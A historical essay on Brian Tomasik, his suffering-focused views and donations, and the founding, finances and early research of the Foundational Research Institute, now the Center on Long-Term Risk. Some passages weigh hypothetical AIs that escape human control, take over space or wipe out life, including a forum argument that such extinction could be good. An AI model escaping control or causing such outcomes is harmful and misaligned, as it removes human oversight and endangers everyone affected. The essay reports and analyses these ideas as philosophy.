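# Brian Tomasik and the founding of the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk

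## Brian Tomasik's work and views before 2013

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, including that of wild animals and, possibly, of computer programs. In 2013 he and a group of Swiss effective altruists started the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which Tomasik describes as a think tank on "crucial considerations for reducing suffering in the long-run future". FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, and Tomasik is now one of its advisers. He had studied computer science at Swarthmore College, and from 2009 to 2013 he worked on Bing's search results at Microsoft and wrote his essays in his spare time.

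Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members hold a suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, over creating happiness. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The term was coined after FRI was founded, and FRI popularised it in 2016 and 2017, but the concern is older. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018), whether someone should put s-risks first depends on how much more weight they give to suffering than to happiness, and on how likely they think s-risks are compared with very good futures. Tomasik says that in 2006 he changed his mind about how much weight to give suffering. His doubts about the future reached a critical point around 2010.

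Most of what follows relies on Tomasik's own recollections, written years after the events. Two interviews, from 2008 and 2012, and dated forum posts allow some checking, but these are also his own accounts, though from closer to the time.

### The website and the turn towards suffering

In the summer of 2005, Tomasik sent some of his philosophical journal entries to a few friends. A year later he wrote with questions to David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce's first thought was to get him a website, and he soon reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com. Tomasik gives this account in his history of the site, Essays on Reducing Suffering, and he gave the same account in 2012 to Robert Wiblin, research director of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin's *Interview with Brian Tomasik* reports that Pearce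 and a technical colleague, James Evans, were still hosting the site free of charge, and that it had drawn about 120,000 visits since 2007.

By his own account, Tomasik was an ordinary utilitarian in the manner of Peter Singer before 2006. He thought that happiness mattered a good deal and that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. That year he came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of an experience like torture. Pearce's writings influenced him, as did a friend who held that no amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He had changed his judgement of how bad the worst experiences are, without learning a new fact or following a formal argument. This judgement greatly affects what one should want from the future. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture cannot welcome a galaxy of mostly happy people if it contains some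 torture, whereas an ordinary utilitarian can.

Tomasik's change of view in 2006 may not have been complete. In 2009 he still called himself a total hedonistic utilitarian, with an "exchange rate" that gave significant weight to the badness of pain. This is a milder position, because enough pleasure can still outweigh the pain. In the 2012 interview, Tomasik told Wiblin that reducing suffering had been his main priority for about 12 years, which points back to 2000, and he did not mention a change of view in 2006. This is compatible with such a change, because a person can spend years working against suffering while also thinking that happiness counts for as much. But the only evidence for the 2006 date is his later recollection.

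In 2008, at a friend's suggestion, Tomasik renamed his website from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He says that he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism and that the word "utilitarianism" put people off, whereas almost everyone supports reducing suffering. The old domain remained in use until 2014. The Hoover Hog, a blog that interviewed him in October 2008 under his pen name Alan Dawrst, already referred to his "essays on reducing suffering", which is consistent with a 2008 name change.

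In that interview, he also compared neglected problems to undervalued securities. Few people look at them, so the expected return on looking may be high. His example was insects. He put the probability that they can suffer at about 0.2, but the argument hardly needs a figure that high. With some 10^18 insects alive, even a probability of one in a million gives an expected 10^12 suffering insects, over a hundred times the number of humans. He applied the same reasoning to simulated minds. It was not at all obvious to him that a computer simulation could be conscious, but he gave it some probability, and if it could, people might one day be able to torture simulations or build simulated hells.

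### The donations, 2009 to 2014

Tomasik first planned to earn money in business and invest it until he was "older and wiser". But Microsoft matched its employees' gifts to American public charities up to a yearly limit, which gave him a reason to donate each year, since he would lose the match on any money he held back. He remembers giving $12,000 a year from 2009 to 2013, and he told Wiblin that this was the limit. His forum posts from 2009 and 2011 put the figure at about $15,000. The difference is small, and he told Wiblin that he sometimes gave a little extra. More importantly, he had to choose a charity every year, so his choices are a record of his opinions.

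Brian Tomasik was active on Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion forum, for most of its history, according to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* page. In a July 2009 post there, *Charities*, Tomasik (2009) asked what various organisations could do with $15,000. He most wanted to promote concern for wild animals but knew of no group that did so. One alternative was Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets on vegetarianism. He estimated that each dollar given to it prevented between 2 and 358 slaughters and between 100 days and 51 years of life on a farm.

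He also estimated the value of a campaign to bring chickens under the American law on humane slaughter. Success would affect about 200 billion birds over 20 years. If the law made slaughter a quarter less painful, that would equal preventing 50 billion slaughters, and if $10 million raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points, each dollar would prevent the equivalent of 2,500. This is far above the top estimate for Vegan Outreach, but Tomasik thought the campaign had the lower expected value. Most of the benefit of vegetarianism came from sparing animals life on the farm, which a count of slaughters leaves out, and he thought leaflets did more to change how people regard animals in the long run.

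Tomasik had different worries about Vegan Outreach. He thought a donation to it could do harm. Less farming might mean more wild animals, and if their lives are bad enough, vegetarianism could cause more pain than it prevents. New activists might also conclude that humans should never interfere with nature, and then oppose help for wild animals.

Within two weeks he was leaning towards the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making a future superintelligent AI safe, or "friendly". By mid-August he had committed, "for one year only". He had known of the institute since 2006 and thought it paid too little attention to animals and to suffering, so he earmarked the money for a topic closer to his concerns than what it would otherwise have studied.

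Another member of the forum, posting as Arepo, objected with a long list of reasons the gift might achieve nothing, each with a fraction to multiply the benefit by. Tomasik agreed with several of them, but replied that even a multiplier of 10^-15 would leave work on the far future well ahead of a charity that cures blindness, because it might affect so many beings. This answers most of the list, if one accepts tiny probabilities of huge payoffs at face value. But Arepo also suggested that if life in the solar system contains more misery than happiness, an AI that wiped it out would be doing good. Arepo entered this as a factor of three quarters, which can only shrink the benefit, whereas this possibility, if true, would turn the benefit into a loss that grows with the number of beings affected.

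In 2010 and 2011, a worry of this kind led Tomasik to change where he donated. He recalls fearing that the institute's focus on preventing human extinction might be harmful on balance. If humanity survived, it could colonise space, which might spread wild animals to other planets and create enormous computing power, some of it used to run minds in pain. He was also unsure whether a friendly AI would be better than a "paperclip maximizer", the standard imaginary example of an AI that pursues a pointless goal with no regard for anyone. A simple-minded paperclip maximizer might stop after turning the solar system into paperclips, whereas a friendly AI would keep civilisation going, and much could still go wrong in it. So he went back to donating to Vegan Outreach, mainly in the hope of spreading concern for animal suffering, which might in time extend to animals in the wild.

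In a July 2011 post, Tomasik wrote that his yearly donations were going to Vegan Outreach. That August, another member imagined a future culture accustomed to tormenting beings in virtual worlds, and Tomasik replied that this was one of the reasons he was "wary of humanity's survival".

In 2012, impressed by measurements made by Nick Cooney of The Humane League, he paid for online advertisements promoting vegetarianism, which Vegan Outreach agreed to run. In 2013 he gave to Effective Animal Activism, now Animal Charity Evaluators, hoping it would multiply the effect of his gift by steering other donors. Most of this is consistent with the interview, in which he told Wiblin that he supported Vegan Outreach and The Humane League each year and had advised Effective Animal Activism's founders. The interview does not mention SIAI, and on its own would suggest that he was a steady donor to animal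 charities. The forum posts show that he had committed money to AI research and then changed course.

By 2014, when he was working for FRI, he was recommending MIRI again. His new reason was compromise between value systems, meaning an agreement that parties with different moral aims each expect to serve them better than fighting for control. He now thought work on AI safety might help bring about a future in which everyone's values got some weight, including those of people who care most about suffering. For him, this outweighed the comparison between friendly AI and the paperclip maximizer, which he still listed as unresolved. He remained ambivalent about Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because he thought its work on risks other than AI might be bad for suffering reducers. He said his opinion of MIRI had gone back and forth repeatedly, and he called even the new estimate highly uncertain.

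### The case for research first

Donors in effective altruism usually ask how much good a charity does per dollar, but Tomasik kept running into the prior question of whether it does more good than harm. In an essay from January 2014, Tomasik (2014) suggested that many charities differ in expected cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and those within one field probably by less than 5, but that some have a negative expected impact. If that is right, a donor who picks the second-best charity in a field can still expect to do part of the good they could have done, while one who picks a charity with negative expected impact can expect to do net harm.

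By March 2013 Tomasik had worked through a numerical example of whether preventing nuclear war would be good. He gave a 70 per cent chance that colonising space would be bad on balance. If a bad outcome counts as −1 and a good one as +1, colonisation has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. He guessed that there was a 0.004 chance of a nuclear war that would end technological progress for good. Preventing such a war would keep colonisation possible, an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. But he also supposed that a war that civilisation survives was 40 times as likely, a chance of 0.16, and that surviving one would leave a more brutal society, making any later colonisation 5 per cent worse. With a 0.2 chance that colonisation happens, preventing those wars gives an expected gain of 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016, equal to the loss.

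The two effects cancel exactly. Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the figures to produce this result, though he found them plausible. All are little more than guesses, and a small change to any one would determine whether preventing nuclear war is good or bad by his values. In the essay, he defended people who work on extinction risks because their work might also make the future more humane. On 19 March he added a note saying that he was now less convinced by this argument and more worried that they were doing harm.

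Other effective altruists have reached the opposite conclusion. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a later essay, starts from a similar doubt: if one extrapolates from the present welfare of humans and of farmed and wild animals, it is unclear whether anyone should support spreading sentient life to other planets. The essay is optimistic partly on the grounds that future agents will probably care about much the same things as people do now. How reassuring this is depends on how heavily one weighs suffering against happiness. A future that is good for nearly everyone may still look bad to someone who thinks that a small amount of extreme suffering outweighs the rest.

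The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a fact or argument that could reverse one's judgement a "crucial consideration". Tomasik had encountered one early on. Until 2005 he believed that animals could not consciously suffer, and he favoured protecting nature. Then Singer's writings persuaded him that animals do suffer, and he came to think that habitat conservation is often harmful because it preserves so many short and painful lives. By 2009 he was using this discovery to argue for giving to speculative research, because if one discovery could overturn his priorities, others might well do the same. But he also thought that knowledge helps only if the people who use it care about the right things, so at some point it might be better to spread concern for suffering than to fund more research.

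By 2014 Tomasik had concluded that research should come first. He argued that people who wanted to reduce suffering should spend the next several years on the many unsettled "foundational" questions before putting much effort into concrete campaigns. Meanwhile, he still gave small sums to Animal Ethics, a new charity concerned with wild animals, which he considered a relatively safe choice.

Tomasik wanted to do such work full-time before the institute existed. In July 2011 he wrote that he was saving the rest of his income partly for projects no charity would fund, such as paying students to study whether insects can suffer, and partly to cover his living costs so that he could one day do this kind of work himself. When Wiblin asked about his plans in 2012, he talked about Effective Animal Activism and Animal Ethics but did not mention a research institute for the long-run future. FRI began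 in July 2013, the year he left Microsoft.

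## How FRI was founded: participants' accounts and financial records

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a Facebook poll to choose a name for a new institute that would research future suffering. The poll is the earliest dated trace of FRI in Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a chronology first written by Issa Rice. Rice gave a source for almost every date, but the sources vary in strength. The timeline dates the founding to July 2013 and cites FRI's own transparency page. The current version of that page, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, gives the same month, but the timeline relied on the page, so they are not independent sources. Neither gives a day. The institute had no name on 11 July and no web address until late August, so "founding" probably meant that a few people agreed to start work.

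The best-attested date is 30 August 2013, when someone registered the domain foundational-research.org. Rice took it from the public registration record, which registrars create automatically, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Rice dates Tomasik's departure from Microsoft to October 2013, citing an interview with him on the blog Everyday Utilitarian, so this date probably comes from Tomasik himself. If it is right, Tomasik was still working at Microsoft during FRI's first few months. The Internet Archive first saved FRI's website on 21 April 2014, so the site could have gone online at any time in the preceding eight months.

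According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, FRI had no expenses in 2013 because volunteers did all the work. Somebody must have paid the small fee for the domain, so this presumably means that no expenses went through FRI's accounts.

### The Swiss group around FRI

Tomasik's Swiss collaborators ran their projects through two associations in Basel: GBS Switzerland, a local chapter of the German humanist foundation Giordano Bruno Stiftung, and Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH). Both associations funded the same projects, and the group had two partly for tax reasons. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the Swiss charity that succeeded them, donations to EACH became tax-deductible slightly earlier, so some large early gifts went to EACH and the group hired some staff through it.

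On its *About us* page, CLR now describes itself as "founded as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation". Taken literally, this does not fit the dates. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and EACH dissolved on 15 December. The published accounts for 2013 and 2014 are those of the two associations, and EAF's own begin with 2015. A December 2015 update on the Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* page also describes the new foundation as having emerged from GBS Switzerland. The group was already recruiting under the name EAF that autumn, but none of these records shows the name in use as early as July 2013. CLR is treating EAF and its predecessors as a single organisation, which is reasonable, since the projects and money carried over. On its transparency page, CLR is more exact about 2015 and attributes that year's work to GBS Switzerland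 and EACH.

It is less clear whether FRI began as another organisation's project. EAF's summary of 2014 describes GBS Switzerland as doing research "in collaboration with" FRI, which suggests that FRI was a separate body. But in February 2015 GBS Switzerland called Tomasik "our researcher" in its introduction to an interview with him, while the biography on the same page called him director of FRI. GBS Switzerland and FRI also shared a blog, Crucial Considerations, which EAF lists as a GBS Switzerland project and Timelines lists as an FRI project. The 2015 accounts treat FRI as one project among several, yet EAF called it a sister organisation in job advertisements that autumn. Most likely, a small circle of people worked together from the start and settled the formal boundaries later.

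FRI was a minor part of this circle's work. In 2013 about 70 per cent of GBS Switzerland's and EACH's spending went on grants to other organisations and about 25 per cent on Sentience Politics, an animal advocacy campaign that launched political initiatives for more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens. That left about 5 per cent for everything else. In 2014 the group and some professional poker players started Raising for Effective Giving (REG), whose members give part of their winnings to charities the group considered highly cost-effective. About 50 players joined in the first months. The group also ran student chapters, camps, talks and a German-language blog.

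### Who counts as a founder

Different sources name Tomasik, Jonas Vollmer and Lucius Caviola as founders of FRI. Tomasik writes in the short biography on his personal website that he "helped to start" FRI, and in his résumé that he "cofounded" it and "helped to create, organize, and advise" it. These descriptions are compatible. The EA Forum also calls him a co-founder, but it lists his résumé among its sources, so it adds little independent support.

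Vollmer's claim appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's current *Team* page, which states that he co-founded CLR in 2013 and used to lead it as co-executive director. An older version of the page, which lists research fellows up to 2023, has the same statement and also describes Caviola, a moral psychologist, as a co-founder of both CLR and EAF. Caviola no longer appears on the page. On his own website, he calls himself co-founder and former director of EAF and gives REG and Sentience Politics as examples of its projects, without mentioning FRI. The omission may mean very little, because that page introduces effective altruism to general readers, and a fundraising scheme among poker players is easier to explain to them than research on the far future.

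Tomasik's entry in both versions of CLR's staff page covers his essays, papers, technology jobs and degree, but not any role in the founding. This is weak evidence that he was not a founder, because the entries are only a few sentences long and differ in what they cover, and his reads like a general author biography. The Facebook poll is stronger evidence of his role. It dates from the month of the founding, before there was much credit to claim, and shows him organising the choice of a name. It cannot show whether he or one of the Swiss first proposed the institute.

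The philosopher Adriano Mannino may also belong on the list. When he resigned as president of its board, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) called him a co-founder of the organisation and "the main creative mind behind many of our activities". The announcement does not mention FRI, but if FRI was one of those activities, Mannino could have influenced it as much as some of the people called founders.

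All of these descriptions come from the people concerned or from organisations writing about their own members and advisers. They are good evidence that someone took part, but much poorer evidence of how much each person did, because someone writing a three- or four-sentence biography doesn't have to divide the credit.

### Money and staff, 2014 to 2016

The financial records are more precise, but the figures for different years measure different things.

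| Year | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | none | FRI's expenses | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| 2014 | USD 28,422 | FRI's expenses | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| 2014 | CHF 29,204 | donations allocated to "Research" | Effective Altruism Foundation |
| 2015 | CHF 72,261 | expenses on FRI | Effective Altruism Foundation |
| 2016 | CHF 566,579 | FRI's income (sum of three items) | Effective Altruism Foundation |

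At the average exchange rate for 2014, 28,422 dollars was about 26,000 Swiss francs, slightly less than the 29,204 francs that GBS Switzerland and EACH allocated to research. Adding the two figures would probably count much of the same money twice. They may differ because one is for spending and the other for donations, and because the research heading also covered the Crucial Considerations blog. Research received 3.7 per cent of the year's donations.

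In 2015 FRI cost 72,261 francs, of which GBS Switzerland paid 64,039 and EACH paid 8,222. The new foundation paid nothing towards FRI that year. FRI made up 6.5 per cent of the group's spending, about the same share as REG, while grants to other charities made up 65 per cent.

Tomasik states in his résumé that he "fundraised the entire 2015 budget". The published breakdown does not show whether this is true, because it does not identify FRI's donors or who approached them. The claim is plausible, since the amount is small enough for one person to have raised from a few supporters. But the year's spending may have differed from the budget. Tomasik may also have written about the budget before the year was over, since another line of the résumé gives a figure "as of May 2015".

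"Entire" may also leave out some of the support FRI received. The group had an office, bookkeeping, fund-raising and communications. In 2014 it put costs that did not belong to a particular project under a general heading, which received 110,894 francs. If FRI used these services, whoever raised that money was also helping to pay for FRI.

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, also lists a recommended grant of 20,000 dollars to Sotala, as a researcher at FRI, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The project was to study whether AI systems could learn concepts as humans do, on the grounds that a system needs concepts like ours to understand our values. The institute announced this round of grants on 1 July 2015 and planned to pay them out on 1 September. If FRI received the money that year, it would have covered about a quarter of the spending, and Tomasik's claim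 would hold only if he helped win the grant. But Kumar gives a contact address at MIRI for Sotala, so FRI may never have received the money.

Tomasik also writes that he hired FRI's first full-time employee, whom he does not name. The financial records give a rough idea of when this could have happened. In 2014, FRI spent well below an ordinary full-time salary in Switzerland, though the amount might have paid someone for part of the year or someone who accepted very little. Its 2015 spending was close to one ordinary Swiss salary. The formal employer may well have been one of the two associations, as it was for others in the group. If so, "hired" would mean that Tomasik found and chose the person.

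Tomasik certainly had some say in recruitment by the autumn of 2015. EAF was short of money but hoped to fill three posts within a few months. One was for a researcher at FRI, ideally full-time and preferably in Switzerland, who would study how AI might develop, technological forecasting and other questions about the far future, with the aim of reducing suffering. Applicants needed strong analytical and quantitative skills, which they could demonstrate by, for example, writing about a related topic on a personal blog. EAF told anyone interested to contact Tomasik or Lukas Gloor, because the two "should be able to determine your fit". Gloor co-wrote an FRI paper on astronomical suffering a year later.

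This is better evidence than the résumé, because EAF wrote it at the time and had a practical reason to send applicants to the right people. It shows that the group trusted Tomasik and Gloor to judge researchers, but not who made the final decision. They were probably choosing among acquaintances, since EAF usually had few applicants, most of whom the team already knew, and most of its employees had first volunteered for the group.

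FRI received 566,579 francs in 2016, nearly eight times what it had spent the year before. Of this, 438,622 francs came from EAF's unrestricted donations, 52,394 from donations earmarked for FRI, and 75,563 from other sources, including exchange-rate differences.

Most of the increase was EAF's choice. Donors who earmarked their gifts gave REG and Sentience Politics each more than twice as much as they gave FRI. EAF nevertheless put half of its unrestricted donations into FRI, after considering its donors' preferences, the board's view of how effective each project was, and how much more money each could use. More than three quarters of FRI's income for 2016 depended on that allocation. Even if Tomasik did raise the whole budget for 2015, EAF's board largely determined FRI's size a year later.

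## The early research on AI and suffering: the published essays

Gloor's *Our Mission*, an archived page from FRI's website, explains why the institute studied the far future and how it chose its topics. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the page under June 2016, three years after the founding, so it is better evidence of what FRI was doing by then than of what Tomasik and the Swiss group intended in 2013.

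Gloor argued that a terrible future would not require cruel people. Attitudes to animals have improved greatly since the Middle Ages, yet people now harm far more animals, because advances in nutrition, veterinary medicine and chemistry made farming more efficient. He feared that space travel and superhuman AI could lead to a similar outcome on a much larger scale. FRI concentrated on AI partly because a superintelligent system could invent other powerful technologies on its own. Such a system would also be very good at preserving its goals, so anyone who influenced those goals might shape the future for thousands or even millions of years. FRI considered AI safety work aimed at preventing the worst outcomes one of the most promising interventions it had found.

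Gloor wrote that FRI would stop doing research, and spend its remaining money on carrying out its recommendations, once further study seemed unlikely to change them. A 2016 report summarised by the Center on Long-Term Risk listed interventions that FRI might eventually turn to. Gloor also conceded that research achieves nothing unless people act differently because of it. The essays are good evidence of what FRI's researchers thought and why, but evidence of whether the work changed anything would have to come from the people they hoped to influence, such as AI developers and policymakers.

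### How AI could multiply suffering

Tomasik first set out his main argument about the far future in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), 19 months before FRI began. The FRI version dates from April 2015, and he kept revising it until 2019, so a given passage may have been written long after the first draft.

The argument begins with the fact that living things on a planet use a tiny fraction of the energy their star gives off. A civilisation that captured more of it could run vastly more computation, and unless very little of that computation involved suffering, total suffering would grow. A superintelligent AI might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens are like, and most of the simulated animals would die painfully soon after birth. Rival AIs might plan for war by simulating huge numbers of battles in fine detail. An AI might also rely on "suffering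 subroutines", component programs whose workings resemble pain in a brain closely enough that we would say they suffer.

Tomasik gave a 70 per cent chance that space colonisation would be bad, judged only by its effect on suffering. He accepted that it would plausibly increase happiness too.

Tomasik also considered whether humans should colonise space to keep out crueller aliens. Suppose colonisation guided by human values is worth −0.5 and colonisation by aliens −1. If humans were sure to stay in control, going first would be better whenever the chance of aliens coming later was above 50 per cent. But if there were an even chance of a rogue AI or ruthless competition taking over from humans, with a result as bad as alien colonisation, human colonisation would be worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75. The chance of aliens would then have to exceed 75 per cent, and Tomasik thought it hard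 to be that confident. The threshold would fall back to 50 per cent if a rogue AI caused no suffering and aliens were as likely as humans to lose control to one.

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* makes a more general case for optimism. People are lazy rather than evil, so they will cause suffering only where it saves them effort, and the most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering. Factory farming is a counterexample so far, although Gloor thought cultured meat might make it obsolete. The argument is weaker for AI, because the most efficient learning programs may need something like pain. It also does not cover simulations that people run for enjoyment.

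In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) argued that it is far from clear that an AI that killed everyone would end suffering, because it would still need robots, scientists and experiments. The essay dates from May 2014, with later additions. To compare an uncontrolled AI with one that humans shape, he made up figures in arbitrary units, with suffering as a negative number.

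| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would think crazy | −10 | none given |
| Creating more universe, if physics allows it | −100 | −70 |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | none given | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | −100 |
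| Sadists with computing power | none given | −15 |
| Ways to reduce suffering not yet imagined | none given | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

The human-inspired future comes out slightly worse. Humans have more empathy than a typical AI would, so their experiments might be gentler, but they are also more likely to want many conscious simulations, such as violent games with monsters that can feel. Changing the figure for those simulations from −100 to −80 would reverse the ranking, as would doubling the allowance for discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. Tomasik wrote that the analysis had "huge error bars" and that considerations he had left out might outweigh everything in it.

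The figures for robots and subroutines depend on how much of an AI's work needs a mind. Tomasik thought that robots navigating and avoiding danger might feel something like stress or fear if they used methods similar to those of animals. But once an AI had built its factories, simple machines following fixed routines might run most of them, with a few intelligent supervisors.

His comparison also leaves out a danger that depends on how well AI safety research goes. An AI with random goals has almost no reason to create humanlike minds, and if people could control an AI, they could correct its mistakes. An AI that had almost the right goals and escaped control might fill space with simulated people, but cut corners in a way that left them insane or in torment. Tomasik therefore thought the risk might be highest when safety research had made some progress, but not enough. This complicates the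 decision whether to fund such research, and it bears on the question that kept changing his opinion of MIRI. He suggested looking for designs that would do less harm if they failed. He thought an escaped AI trying to minimise something, such as cancer, would be much better than one trying to maximise something.

### Compromise instead of a fight for control

Tomasik preferred that people worried about suffering let others colonise space in return for safeguards, rather than try to stop them. He thought somebody would probably develop the technology anyway, and that open opposition could give suffering reducers a bad name. Tomasik said he got this idea from Carl Shulman, whose writing on AI and effective altruism he often drew on, and that he resisted it at first.

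Tomasik (2013) worked out the reasoning in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay he began on 26 July 2013, fifteen days after the poll on the new institute's name. He writes that a discussion with Lucius Caviola inspired it. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most of the habitat. Both are racing to build the first general AI, and the winner will control the future. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with an even chance of winning, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50.

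But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore remove the 60 per cent of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Both sides gain because each gives up what it values least. If the ecologists considered the result 60 per cent as good as winning, each side would get 60 for certain.

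The weaker side gets less when the odds are uneven. Suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, so that fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik assumed that if the welfarists get a value of *A*, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − *A*²/100. Any deal that gives the welfarists more than 20 and the ecologists more than 80 is better for both than fighting. He chose among these deals using a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. That product is close to its highest when the welfarists get 34 and the ecologists get about 88, which are gains of 14 and about 8 over fighting.

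This can make compromise look fairer than it is. The split depends on power, so the beings who would suffer count only as far as a powerful party cares about them. Tomasik admitted this and saw no way to avoid it.

He also described cases in which the argument fails. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, an even chance of controlling all matter (*M*) is worth ½*M*² to them, but half the matter for certain is worth only (*M*/2)² = ¼*M*², so they would rather gamble. Two sides also gain nothing from compromise if they want completely incompatible things and each value every extra unit of resources as much as the last. Some people regard certain values as sacred, and offering them money makes them less willing to compromise.

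Even where a deal would help both sides, each must trust the other to keep it. Peaceful societies enforce deals with contracts and courts. The winner of a race to build AI might have no opponents left to hold it to a promise. Tomasik called the study of how to make compromise work in such conditions "an urgent research area". Inspection between galaxies would be difficult because a distant region could destroy the inspectors. He suggested keeping a balance of factions in every region to check one another locally, or agreeing on the division before anyone left Earth. An early agreement would last only if the AIs carrying it out kept their goals for billions of years, which he thought would be very hard to ensure.

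Repeated dealings can also support cooperation without courts, since each side can withdraw its help if the other cheats. Tomasik thought AI would probably develop gradually, with many occasions for such dealings. They help in the early stages of a race but do little in the last stage, when the leader no longer needs anyone's future cooperation.

### Could simple programs suffer?

Suffering subroutines are a concern only if a program can have morally important experiences without being a complete copy of a human mind. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) defended the stronger claim that some learning programs already in use have "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance". He wrote most of the paper in March and April 2014 and released it as a preprint that October.

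In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brought more reward than it had predicted. In one common form, the program learns from the prediction error

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *V*(*s*) is the future reward it had predicted from its previous situation, *V*(*s*′) is the reward it predicts from its new one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If it had predicted 5, then receives 2 and now predicts 4, with γ = 0.99, the error is 2 + 3.96 − 5 = 0.96. Things have gone better than expected, and the program becomes more inclined to act that way again. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the brain carry a very similar signal.

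Tomasik combined this similarity with two further premises. One is that sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many relevant mental operations a system performs and how complex they are. The other is that reward learning, unlike arithmetic, is relevant to welfare because it gives a system goals it can meet or fail to meet. He concluded that a simple program with this kind of learning deserves a little moral concern. He added that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still give some probability to such a program being conscious.

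The similarity to dopamine is weaker evidence of feeling than it appears because, as Tomasik pointed out, dopamine is not the same as pleasure. After training, dopamine rises when a cue predicts food, whereas people mostly enjoy eating the food. If anything in the equation corresponds to pleasure, it is probably *r*, but the best-established parallel with the brain is between δ and dopamine.

Tomasik based his argument for degrees of sentience partly on evolution. If consciousness had appeared all at once, some completely unconscious parents would have had a conscious child, even though one generation differs very little from the next. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but it does not show that every simple system has some sentience, because sentience could have increased gradually from zero.

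Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, pressed Tomasik on his view of consciousness in October 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), they agreed that consciousness is physical, depends on what a system does and has no sharp boundary. But Muehlhauser thought that a system must have certain features working together before it has any consciousness, while Tomasik by then held that everything has at least a little. Tomasik treated consciousness as a concept with typical examples at its centre. He reasoned that everything, even an electron, lies at some finite distance from that centre and so fits the concept slightly.

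Muehlhauser replied that nobody uses other concepts this way. He argued that someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel a slight affection for sea slugs just because they are not infinitely different from those buildings. He called the view a special case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

Tomasik agreed that ordinary conversation ignores such remote cases, but thought they might matter to someone trying to maximise or minimise a total. He kept the tiny numbers because the universe has about 10^80 electrons, so even a minute weight for each could add up. The result depends heavily on the weight chosen. If an electron had more than about 10^−70 of a person's moral weight, electrons together would outweigh everyone now alive. He had no estimate of the actual weight. He also disliked the idea that suffering in basic physics might dominate his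 moral decisions, so in practice he gave some weight to other theories as well. His concern about learning programs can still hold despite Muehlhauser's objection, because these programs, unlike electrons, share specific operations with animal brains.

Muehlhauser and Tomasik were both functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on what a system does. Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which looks for a mathematical description of experience, criticized this view in a post that Timelines dates to 20 July 2017. Johnson argued that if people must decide for themselves what counts as suffering, they have no principled way to settle disagreements. Tomasik thought that many animals suffer, while Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who also regarded minds as computations, was confident that they do not.

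Johnson also argued that no objective fact determines which computation a physical object is carrying out. Under a contrived enough interpretation, the movements of popcorn in a shaken bag could represent the steps of a program that simulates torture. Tomasik himself had written that computations depend on the observer. Johnson thought that if this were true, nobody could establish whether a machine was suffering, and an institute meant to prevent such suffering could not achieve its purpose.

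One commenter answered the popcorn example with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's test of whether access to the process helps anyone solve the problem faster. Popcorn would not help, because whoever devised the interpretation would have to do all the computing. This is a reason to dismiss the most contrived cases, but it would not settle the dispute over animals. Another commenter noted that rival theories of mind do not by themselves settle which beings are conscious either.

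The reply most relevant to FRI came from one of its researchers, who was not convinced by Tomasik's view that suffering has no objective definition and was working on three papers that did not assume it. This weakens Johnson's claim that the view would ruin FRI's research. It also means that Tomasik's essays on consciousness, though influential, did not represent an agreed position within the institute.

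### What colleagues added

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gave the concern a name, "s-risk". They defined an s-risk as a risk of far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. They objected to discussing the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, because humanity might survive in a terrible world, and because some outcomes in which humans die out contain much more suffering than others. As in Tomasik's 2011 essay, their main worry was space colonisation, by humans or by an AI with the wrong goals.

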